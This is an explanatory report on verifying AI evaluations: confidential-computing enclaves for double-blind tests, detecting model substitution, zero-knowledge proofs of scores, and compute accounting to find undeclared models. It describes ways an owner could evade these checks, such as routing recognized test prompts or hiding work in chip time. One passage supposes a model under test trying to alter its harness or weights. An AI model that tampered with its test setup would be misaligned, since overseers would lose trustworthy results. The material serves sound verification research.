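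For AVERI's test, the enclave ran on Google Cloud, in a machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical report on the pilot, Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and its own code. They confirm that they want to work together.
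2. One of them starts an enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software, to check what is running.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock of its model or test for the other to practice on. They can skip this step when the model uses a standard interface.
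5. Each uploads its private assets and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary. The enclave runs nothing yet.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code, along with a certificate about the blacked-out parts, and tells the enclave whether it approves.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

In the pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The answers revealed slightly more about the model than a final score alone would have, but no more than a paying customer can learn. Seeing them also let AVERI tell refusals from garbled answers.

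### Approving code that nobody may read

In the sixth step, each party has to approve a program it can't fully read. The owner's code may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal how the evaluator scores the answers. Either program could also contain a line that copies the other side's secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues' solution is to restrict which functions the secret code can call. Even when a model's design is original, the code that runs it mostly adds, multiplies and rearranges arrays of numbers, using standard functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. Some of these functions can send data over a network, while others only calculate. The parties draw up an allow-list of functions that only calculate, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out passages call nothing outside the list. Hidden code that can call only these functions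 cannot send the prompts anywhere, whatever else it does with them inside the enclave.

The evaluator can black out parts of its code in the same way. Its allow-list also has to exclude functions that could reveal the owner's intellectual property, presumably because hidden code might otherwise copy some of the weights into the result the evaluator receives.

An allow-list limits where hidden code can send data, but it doesn't show that the code runs the model properly. Code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still add small errors to the model's calculations and lower its score. An owner has no reason to do this when testing its flagship, but in a ranking it might want a stronger model to rank below a weaker one. The evaluator could make this harder by requiring all models with the same architecture to run on identical code, so that a crude attempt to lower one model's score would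 lower the others' scores too.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

In the pilot, some of Google's code ran without inspection or an allow-list check. To check all of it against the allow-list, engineers would have had to rebuild the software that runs Gemini from open-source parts, which Trask and colleagues judged too large a job for the project. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement but then had to trust that the unseen code had no way to leak AVERI's prompts.

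This trust mattered more because Google owned the model, operated the cloud, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report. The company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from was therefore running the enclave, and it presumably had physical access to the servers. The 2024 trial avoided this conflict of interest by using Microsoft's cloud. Google Cloud's newer option to have Intel check the attestation would remove one of Google's three roles.

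Outsiders also can't fully verify the operating system inside the enclave. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so outsiders can't reproduce it to confirm the hashes.

Google had little reason to spy on a safety test of a small model that was already on sale. It would have more reason to spy on a test that could lead a government to restrict its best model, so the same set-up would be much less convincing for that test.

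The published results also lack detail. Trask and colleagues give no scores for either set of prompts and don't state how many prompts they used. They refer to the AILuminate standard as version 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The scores would have allowed a useful check, though a demonstration of a method can reasonably omit them. If an evaluator runs some expendable prompts both in the enclave and through the company's ordinary service, similar scores would suggest that the model behaves normally inside the enclave.

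### Lawyers, reviewers and a lock icon

Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now the work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than the computing overhead. They want to reduce that work with standard attestation procedures that need almost no human effort. The procedures would work like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Participants in the 2024 trial had already asked for something similar.

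That goal seems realistic for routine tests, where the same code runs repeatedly. It is less clear how much it would help in a dispute over which of a lab's models is strongest. Software can confirm that the approved program ran, but people still have to decide whether the program tests every model fairly, and both sides have a stake in that decision.

The team also plans to revisit the weaknesses in the attestation and the parts of Google's code that nobody could inspect. It speculates that enclaves could make it safer to test very advanced models on skills such as hacking. If a model tried to change its harness or its own weights, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. The pilot's attestation hashes each layer of software only as it loads, so to catch later changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself while the test runs.

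In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, and the work will inform voluntary standards. The agreement's aims are broad and include measuring AI's effects on productivity, but the announcement does not mention comparing a lab's unreleased models.

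Medical researchers face a similar problem, because hospitals can't hand over patient records and companies don't want to hand over their models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that a platform for testing medical AI now runs on Google's confidential computing service. If hospitals and their lawyers get used to approving such tests, some of that experience might carry over to AI labs.

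The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September, could help move the enclave off the owner's cloud. It keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets the owner's conditions, and the owner can later withdraw access. A lab could then send its weights to a neutral party's data center. The standard is still a developer preview. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the public test suite uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU, so passing all 91 tests shows only that the logic works. It also warns that if an attacker has already extracted a signing key from the hardware, the signature will still look valid.

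### Could the same set-up rank a lab's models?

The pilot provides almost no evidence about which of Google's models is the most capable, and nobody involved claims that it does. Google chose the model, which was neither new nor large. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* dates a preview of the model to June 2025. By March 2026 Google had a successor, for which it published *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). Anyone could therefore have known that the model in the enclave was not Google's latest, and the pilot did not check what other models the company had.

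The prompts were also unsuited to ranking models by capability, because they test whether a model gives harmful answers, and a model that refuses scores well. If a lab tested all its models on them, a helpful-only version of its flagship would probably score near the bottom, even though it might be as capable as any model the lab has.

But the pilot does help with a practical problem in ranking models. An evaluator normally can't reuse its prompts once a model's owner may have seen them. If the enclave worked as intended, Google still hasn't seen AVERI's prompts, so AVERI can use them again. An evaluator could give the same secret questions to every model on a lab's declared list, then to the models the lab trains next year, and compare the results question by question.

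PySyft's procedure would need only modest changes to compare several models. The owner would publish one mock interface for all its models and upload several sets of weights, and both parties would approve a single program that runs the whole comparison.

Code review time would depend on how similar the models are. In the 2024 trial, people took almost 27 minutes to agree, and the computers then ran for 71 seconds. At those rates, eight models that share one program would take about 36 minutes, while eight that need separate reviews would take about 3 hours and 44 minutes. Real programs are far longer than the one in that trial, but the comparison should still roughly hold. Checkpoints from one training run normally use the same code, so a single review could cover dozens of them. An experimental model with a new architecture, which may be the one outsiders most want to test, would need its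 own review.

The right to switch off the enclave also matters more in a ranking. An owner that hosts the enclave could end a run, blame a technical fault and ask to start again with different settings. The evaluator should either host the enclave or have the owner agree in advance that the final record will include every interrupted run.

Capability tests would also require more software inside the enclave. The model only has to answer a safety prompt, but for a programming or hacking test it may also need files, tools and a network of practice machines. These would all have to be inside the enclave, because it is designed to cut software off from the outside world. The parties would then have more code to review, and they would need to check any tool that can send data especially carefully.

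### Larger models

The H100 in the pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory. If the chip held all the model's weights at two bytes each, the model had at most 40 billion parameters. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored the same way, would need 50 such chips for its weights alone.

This calculation also shows that the choice of machine can leak information. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), an outsider who knows which hardware ran a model can put an upper limit on its size, and labs may consider even that limit secret. A test that compares several models should therefore run them all on the same machine, large enough for the biggest.

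McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a trial with a much larger model. They write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in its success. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The trial tested the technical setup for "de facto white-box" access, which Alejandro Tlaie of Pour Demain had earlier helped to propose. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's internal signals as it runs. Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the trial did not test whether a lab would trust the arrangement with a secret model.

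The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with vllm-lens attached. The slowdown is larger with vllm-lens because the computer's main processor has to send the GPU more instructions, and the enclave encrypts the traffic between them, which adds a small delay each time. Normally, the processor records the hundreds of operations needed for one token, then uses a single instruction to tell the GPU to replay them. vllm-lens has to run its own code between the model's layers, so the processor must send the operations individually.

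Most of the slowdown from looking inside a model, however, comes from attaching the inspection tool rather than from the enclave. In a second configuration, for which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name the model, attaching the tool outside an enclave raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, about three and a half times as long. The enclave then raised it to 2.168 seconds. They expect that using the slow method only for the layers the evaluator is studying could reduce the slowdown.

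These measurements are more informative than the overhead of under 5% that Trask and colleagues quote for their system. They took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post and report no measurement from the pilot. The figure may be about right for plain prompts on one chip, but it is too low for the deeper access that evaluators want. If a test limits each model's running time, the evaluator should allow for the slowdown, or a large model could lose points just because it ran in an enclave.

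The largest models need several machines, and neither trial used more than one. Trask and colleagues name this as their next milestone. It would require encrypted connections between the machines, and they also want to run the evaluator's code without revealing the model's architecture. After the 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that communication between chips could leak secrets, because the timing of messages may reveal how a model's computation is divided among them. They also noted that somebody would have to schedule the machines and negotiate who pays for them.

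Labs may solve much of this for commercial reasons. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November it was testing "private inference", in which customers' prompts go to an enclave that even the provider can't look into. Anthropic has published a white paper on the same idea. A lab that served its biggest models this way would have done most of the engineering for a double-blind test.

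Miller also describes a recent reason for caution about relying on enclaves. A security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. A marketplace for AI models afterwards disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs all its models in enclaves. Three providers are a small sample, but if Phala was responsible for a leak, it happened despite the kind of hardware protection that a double-blind test depends on.

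## Proving which model was tested

An enclave can show how well one set of weights did on a test, but not that the lab uses the same weights outside the enclave. A lab that wants to avoid restrictions could submit a weaker model than the one its staff use, and a lab that wants customers could submit a stronger one than the one it sells.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution and studies it among companies that sell access to models. These companies can save money by running a smaller or more compressed model than the one the customer ordered. Most of the evidence comes from this market because anyone can buy access and look for changes. For example, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion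 parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The company announced this in its public changelog, but a customer who missed the notice could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

### Three questions about identity

Whether two models are "the same" depends on what the evaluator needs to know:

- **Did two tests use the same weights?** This matters when an evaluator compares a score with last year's.
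- **Are the tested weights the ones in use?** A lab could test one file and run another.
- **Was the whole system the same?** This includes the harness, computing budget and safeguards.

Matching weights don't prove that two systems are the same. Three times in 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A check of the weights would presumably have found nothing wrong in either case.

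### Comparing hashes

If the evaluator can get a hash of each file, checking the weights is simple:

1. Before the test, the owner computes a hash of the weights and publishes it next to the model's name.
2. The enclave loads the weights, computes its own hash of what it loaded, and includes this hash in a signed record with the test result.
3. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, the enclave ran the file that the owner named.
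4. At the next test, the evaluator compares the new hash with the old one in the same way.

The enclave has to compute the hash itself, because otherwise an owner could copy the published hash into the record and load a different file. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so a match is very strong evidence that the files are identical.

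The signed record can cover more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes such a record, designed for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. It links hashes of the applicant's document to the time, the output, and a measurement of the model and scoring rules. An evaluator of a lab's models could also include hashes of the harness, the system prompt and the safety filters. The computing budget can't be hashed like a file, so the enclave would have to log how many tokens each run used.

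To show that the tested weights are the ones in use, the lab could serve its staff and customers from enclaves that report the same hash. This might not be much of a burden, because an enclave slows ordinary use only slightly. But each report covers only the server that produced it, so the lab could run a different model on a server without an enclave, and the evaluator would receive no report from that server.

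### When a small change produces a new hash

A hash changes completely when any number in the file changes, so it doesn't show how similar two models are. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters for a single step, on one example. The distance between the old and new weights (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) was 0.000013 with ordinary fine-tuning and about 0.000000004 with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. The hash of either new model would look as unrelated to the original's hash as that of a model from another company.

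Compression also changes the hash. Providers often store each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the file but usually has little effect on the model's ability. Cai and colleagues compared five models with their 8-bit versions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | Original | 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9% | 71.9% |
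| Qwen2 72B | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 58.7% |

Compression is not always harmless, however. On competition mathematics, the smaller Llama model fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

An honest owner that tests the original and deploys a compressed copy will therefore fail the hash comparison. A dishonest owner could exploit the same weakness. If a regulator restricts a model by its hash, the owner can change one weight and present the result as a new model. It can also claim that an untested and much stronger model is a lightly adjusted version of the tested one.

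The safest rule is to test the exact file in use. If that file is a compressed copy of a tested model, the owner could instead do the compression in an enclave, which would load the tested file, apply an agreed compression program and sign the hashes of the input and output. That would prove that the compressed file came from the tested one, and a short comparison on the same questions could then check that its ability hadn't changed much. Fine-tuning is harder to verify this way because it can take far longer and the training data may be secret. It can also add abilities that the original test didn't measure.

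### Comparing answers instead of files

An evaluator who can't get a hash of the model in use may still be able to send it prompts, but checking whether its answers are identical to those of a known copy doesn't work. Language models normally choose words partly at random, and even without this randomness the same weights can produce different text on different machines. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with every model set to choose the most likely word each time. The outputs never matched exactly. One cause is that servers process several people's requests together, which can slightly change how numbers round.

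Evaluators compare how often a model gives each answer, which works as a statistical fingerprint. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that a fingerprint for tracing a stolen model should survive fine-tuning, whereas a test for substitution should react to any change.

One test checks whether a service is running the model it claims to run. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the service and many from a trusted copy of the claimed model, scores each answer by how likely the trusted copy would be to produce its words, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers land on some ranks much more often than others, the models probably differ.

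Honest providers complicate this comparison because they use different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to allow for that. Their method also needs the claimed model's weights. For each token in an answer, it computes the surprisal *s*, which is higher when the model considers that token less likely. It subtracts H, the average surprisal the model would expect from its own choices at that point, and combines the results into a score for the whole answer:

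z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. If the claimed model wrote the answer, z should usually be close to zero. A provider that sets a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, will raise z for all its answers. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the z values add up to about zero, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3.

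If z followed a bell curve exactly, about one in 740 answers from an honest service would score above 3, an average of 0.27 per batch of 200. Legitimate settings, such as penalties for repeating words, produce more scores above 3, so the method flags a service only if the count exceeds a limit between five and eight, depending on the model and the type of request.

Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 services that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check. They flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. To simulate cheating, they replaced a tenth of the answers with answers from another model. The table shows how often 200 requests were enough to detect the substitution when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B.

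| Source of the replaced answers | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Sibling with a different architecture | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |

The method distinguishes unrelated models well but struggles with closely related ones. Even when a quarter of the long answers came from the previous release on the developer's platform, it detected the substitution only 7% of the time. On short answers, it flagged services that used heavily compressed weights in at most 1.3% of audits. It might also miss some cases where a provider replaces every answer, because the temperature adjustment is meant to absorb differences that affect the whole batch. A lab's neighboring checkpoints are probably more alike than two public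 releases, so this test seems unlikely to distinguish those checkpoints reliably.

### A fingerprint that doesn't need the weights

The evaluator has no trusted copy of a secret model. The enclave could score the served model's answers against the tested weights, but the evaluator would need the owner's permission for another run. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs only a record of earlier answers, not the weights.

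The method relies on prompts for which a model's reply has two almost equally likely first words. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but on these prompts the model switches between the two. A tiny change in the weights can make one word more likely, and that word then appears every time. The researchers find such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later send each one three more times to compare.

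The later check uses five prompts because three answers to one prompt are weak evidence. A model that picks each of two words half the time will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. An unchanged model would do this on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time, so seeing that result would be good evidence of a change.

In controlled tests on nine small open models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. For models that had received only one step of fine-tuning, the figure was 87%. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the one at Together AI. The method needs suitable prompts, which they found on only about 78% of the 131 services they searched.

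An evaluator could record these answers in the enclave during a capability test and later put the same prompts to the model on sale. A mismatch would not prove substitution, because new chips or software can also break a tie. In the earlier study of token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes across 189 services in about four months. They contacted four providers about some of these, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the researchers could not establish what had changed.

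A match is not conclusive either. An owner that recognizes the test prompts can send them to the tested model and everything else to another one. Very short, strange prompts are easy to recognize, so Zhu and colleagues use prompts that look like ordinary requests. Mei and colleagues also cite research showing that a provider can fake a fingerprint. If only staff can use a model, the evaluator can't send it any prompts unless the lab gives it access.

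### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can tie a score to particular weights without an enclave. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of this for arbitrary machine-learning models. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) The procedure works like this:

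1. The owner converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions and commits to its weights with a hash.
2. It runs the model on every test question and produces a proof for each answer. Each proof contains the hash, so anyone can see that all the answers came from the same weights.
3. It publishes the answers and proofs, or produces one further proof that the answers add up to the claimed score. The further proof costs more but keeps the answers secret.

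Later, the evaluator can pick an answer that the model gave to a user and challenge the lab to prove that the same weights produced it. If the lab secretly uses another model for 10% of requests, 29 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests. If it does so for 1%, the same chance requires 299 challenges. The lab can answer users immediately and produce the proofs afterwards, but it must keep a record of the requests. The evaluator also needs a complete list of requests to choose from, which is difficult to obtain for a lab's internal use.

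In 2024, generating these proofs took too much time and storage to be practical for all but tiny models. Each proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key file. Each token needed its own proof, so a 200-token answer would have taken more than six days on one machine.

Proving has become much faster. At FlashProve's speed, proving a test with 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take just under eight hours for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. If that speed holds up in practice, Bicakci's April 2026 judgment that these proofs are prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters is too pessimistic for short answers. But proving a single task on which an AI agent produces a million tokens would still take about 16 hours.

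Other systems try to reduce the work or spread it out. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, which lets many machines work at once, and the evaluator checks the commitment to the weights against the model's announced identity. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that can reportedly support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with a constant proof size and checking time. This makes checking easy for the evaluator, but the owner still has to produce the proof.

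Another method requires much less computation. The model's owner commits to all the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, then reveals a small selection for checking. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that, on a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4. However, each proof includes some of the weights, so it is not zero-knowledge, and an owner would probably accept only a limited number of checks on its best model.

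Even a valid proof may be less informative than it looks. Proof systems usually round a model's numbers, so the model in the proof can differ slightly from the one in use. For a programming test, a complete private proof would also have to cover running the code the model wrote, and a test with many tools would be even harder to cover. The owner can also see the questions, so it could train a model on them and then produce a valid proof that this model got a perfect score.

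### Keeping the tested file for later

One proposal for public models combines several of these methods. The developer would include a hash in the public name of every snapshot it deploys, so customers could distinguish versions that would otherwise share a name. An enclave would run the tests described in the model's safety report and keep a complete, unalterable record of the questions and answers. The developer would also place the tested file in escrow, where it would stay secret until an agreed point, such as when public models were stronger in every area of concern. Until then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model had produced particular answers.

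Escrow gives outsiders a chance to repeat the test, which a hash alone doesn't. If the developer had tampered with the harness or left out bad results, researchers could eventually find out. The prospect of being caught might deter cheating even if the file stayed secret for years. But the repeat test would come too late to prevent harm from a model already in use, and the escrow holder would become an attractive target for thieves.

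To repeat the test exactly, researchers would need software that makes the model give the same answers every time. Developers can build such software, but ordinary services don't usually provide it, as the mismatched outputs in Cai and colleagues' experiment show. Without it, they could still check the hash and see whether the new scores were close to the old ones.

The proposal requires a hash only for released snapshots, so it would miss a model that staff use for six months before its release. To cover internal models, the developer could publish a hash when staff first get access, which would reveal that a model exists but nothing about its design. Outsiders would still depend on the developer to do this for every model.

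All of this evidence is about the model the lab names. The lab could publish that model's hash, test it in an enclave, put the file in escrow and serve it to customers, and every check would pass even if the lab had a stronger model it never mentioned.

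## Checking that no stronger model was left out

The claim that a model is a lab's most capable covers every model the lab has, including any that outsiders don't know about. Suppose a lab declares five models and an evaluator correctly finds that one of them, model A, is the best. The lab may also have an undeclared sixth model that is better than A, and improving the tests of the declared models would not reveal it.

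The argument has four steps:

1. A is the lab's most capable model only if no other model in the lab beats it.
2. A test is evidence only about the models that take it.
3. The lab decides which models take it.
4. So no test result can establish that A is the lab's most capable model without separate evidence that the list is complete.

The evaluator's best chance is to look for evidence of other models in sources the lab doesn't fully control. The search will rarely be conclusive, because finding nothing doesn't quite prove that no stronger model was left out, though finding one would disprove it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements between countries.

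Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's declarations are both correct and complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply this distinction to AI. One rule they consider would require a country to share its best-performing models, so someone would have to check that each shared model outperforms the developer's other models. They point out that an evaluator with a perfect set of tests could still be unaware of hidden models that it should be testing.

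A lab could produce a hidden model through undeclared work on computers the evaluator knows about, or on computers the evaluator doesn't know about. A careful cheater will choose whichever the evaluator is less likely to notice. If the evaluator has a 95% chance of noticing a secret training run in a known data center but only a 30% chance of noticing a secret data center, the chance of catching the cheater is about 30%.

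Searching for a hidden model is nearly hopeless. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 4 terabytes and would fit on two consumer drives at about $90 each, the price Baker and colleagues cite. Training such a model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are much harder to hide, so most proposals look for the computing used to train a model.

### A list the lab can't rewrite

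A lab can at least make it hard to change its claims later. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya suggests requiring developers to commit to all their checkpoints, during and after training, with at least one independent body, which would receive only hashes. The rule would also cover harnesses and anything else the developer uses to get the best performance from a model.

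A lab may have thousands of checkpoints, so it is convenient to publish one value that covers them all. A Merkle tree does this by hashing hashes together in pairs. With four files, it works like this:

1. The lab hashes each file, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It joins h₁ and h₂ and hashes the pair to get h₁₂. It does the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. It joins h₁₂ and h₃₄ and hashes them to get a single value, the root. It publishes the root with the date and the number of files.

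If the evaluator asks for file 3, the lab supplies it with h₄ and h₁₂. The evaluator hashes the file to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the published root. A substitute file would give a different root. The other three files stay secret, and even with a million files the lab would supply only 20 hashes. Because the file contains weights, the lab would give it to an enclave instead of the evaluator, and the enclave could also run the model to confirm that it works as described.

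A lab that publishes a root every week can't later add a model to an old list or remove one. When it eventually releases a model, outsiders can ask where that model, or the checkpoint it came from, appears in the earlier lists. If OpenAI had published weekly roots while GPT-4 was still internal but left GPT-4 off the lists, it would have had trouble explaining the omission at release. This check would not catch the omission of a model that the lab never releases or mentions.

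The evaluator can also check how one checkpoint led to the next. Baker and colleagues describe rerunning random segments of training on computers the evaluator trusts and checking that the results roughly match the lab's. If the lab had removed three weeks from the middle of a run, rerunning the recorded training from the checkpoint before the gap wouldn't produce the checkpoint after it. But the lab could still copy a listed checkpoint, train the copy further in secret and never list the result, because the history of the listed models would remain genuine.

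An evaluator with a complete list of checkpoints can still miss the strongest model by examining the wrong ones. Suppose a lab lists 10,000 checkpoints and describes its strongest as a failed experiment. An evaluator who examines 300 at random has a 3% chance of picking it. Random checks are good at finding a fault that affects many entries, but the strongest model may be only one entry. The evaluator should therefore also deliberately choose some checkpoints, such as those that had the most training or those the lab's staff use heavily.

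Storing the checkpoints should be affordable for a lab that can buy 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. At 4 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill about $1.8 million worth of consumer drives, though data-center storage costs more.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting checks whether a lab's declared work explains everything its chips did. In outline, Baker and colleagues propose the following:

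1. The lab declares its clusters of AI chips and the large jobs it ran on them. Secure hardware holds the models, data and code, so the evaluator can check them without seeing them.
2. The evaluator reruns parts of the declared jobs to confirm that they are genuine.
3. It calculates how many operations the jobs needed. For a typical language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Training 1 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.
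4. It estimates separately how much work the chips did, and compares the two figures.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the declared jobs explain 90% of the lab's computing, 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations are unexplained. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the unexplained operations could include a training run of that size. A model trained from scratch on a tenth of the lab's computing would probably be weaker than the lab's flagship, unless the lab had found a much better training method, which the evaluator can't rule out.

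The weak point in this calculation is the assumed 40% utilization. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Baker and colleagues report that utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Suppose the declared jobs add up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which would account for all of the chips' time at 40% utilization. If the lab's engineers secretly achieved higher utilization, they finished the declared work early and could have used the remaining time for undeclared work.

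| Utilization the lab really achieved | Operations possible in 90 days | Operations left for secret work |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | none |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |

To be safe, the evaluator could assume the highest utilization that seems achievable in practice, but an honest lab with less efficient software would then look guilty. If the evaluator assumes 50% and the lab achieved only 40%, a fifth of its chip time will seem to be missing. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such labs technical help to become more efficient.

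Power meters provide another estimate. If P(t) is the power the chips draw at time t, and η(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule of energy, then

total operations = ∫ P(t) · η(t) dt

Measuring P is fairly easy, but η depends on the type of calculation, how much data moves through memory, the clock speed and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. In the example, an error of 5% in η would leave the evaluator unsure about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training programs often recompute results instead of storing them, so the hardware does more operations than the model strictly needs. A lab could pass off secret work as recomputation unless the rules limit how much it may claim.

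The evaluator could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that each declared job should produce. It is unclear whether a lab could imitate that pattern with fewer chip-hours and use the rest for other work. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers hosted by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes power measurements as noisy and coarse. Coarse measurements can suit a lab that fears leaking commercial secrets, but they make a small hidden job harder to find.

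### Recording individual jobs

Cankaya expects that knowing the total amount of computing won't be enough to catch secret AI development, and proposes recording individual jobs. Network taps would hash all the data entering or leaving a group of servers and send the evaluator only the hashes, while the lab kept the data. Later, the evaluator would choose some hashes at random, and the lab would have to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers. These would rerun the work and report whether it was what the lab had claimed. A lab that couldn't produce the matching data would fail the check.

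If a share p of the recorded work is undeclared, the chance that n random checks find some of it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After 1,000 checks that find nothing, the evaluator can be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%. In the example, 0.3% of the quarter's computing is about 9 × 10²³ operations, far less than power meters could detect. A bigger data center doesn't require more checks.

This calculation works only if each record covers about the same amount of computing and the taps capture all the traffic. Both conditions are hard to meet during training because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Cankaya expects that the taps would have to surround a large group of chips, perhaps the entire cluster, or sample the traffic inside it. Ordinary use of a model is easier to monitor because a few hundred chips can form a self-contained group.

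A failed check doesn't prove that the lab cheated, since a bug in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flips a bit could also cause one. If the lab can blame every failure on a technical fault, it has little reason to fear the checks, but if the evaluator treats every failure as cheating, the arrangement won't last. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to learn what typical false alarms look like and agree in advance on how to investigate them.

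The evaluator could also test whether a server has room for a hidden model by filling its memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. A server that answers in time must still be holding the data. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. But the test only covers those servers at one moment, and the lab could keep a copy of the model on a drive elsewhere.

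### How a stronger model can still go unnoticed

A lab can make a stronger model by further training one it has already declared, for example on programming or mathematics. If this takes 10²⁴ operations, the 100,000 chips in the example could do it in about seven hours, using only 0.3% of the quarter's computing. The evaluator won't notice the extra training if the power estimate can be off by several percent.

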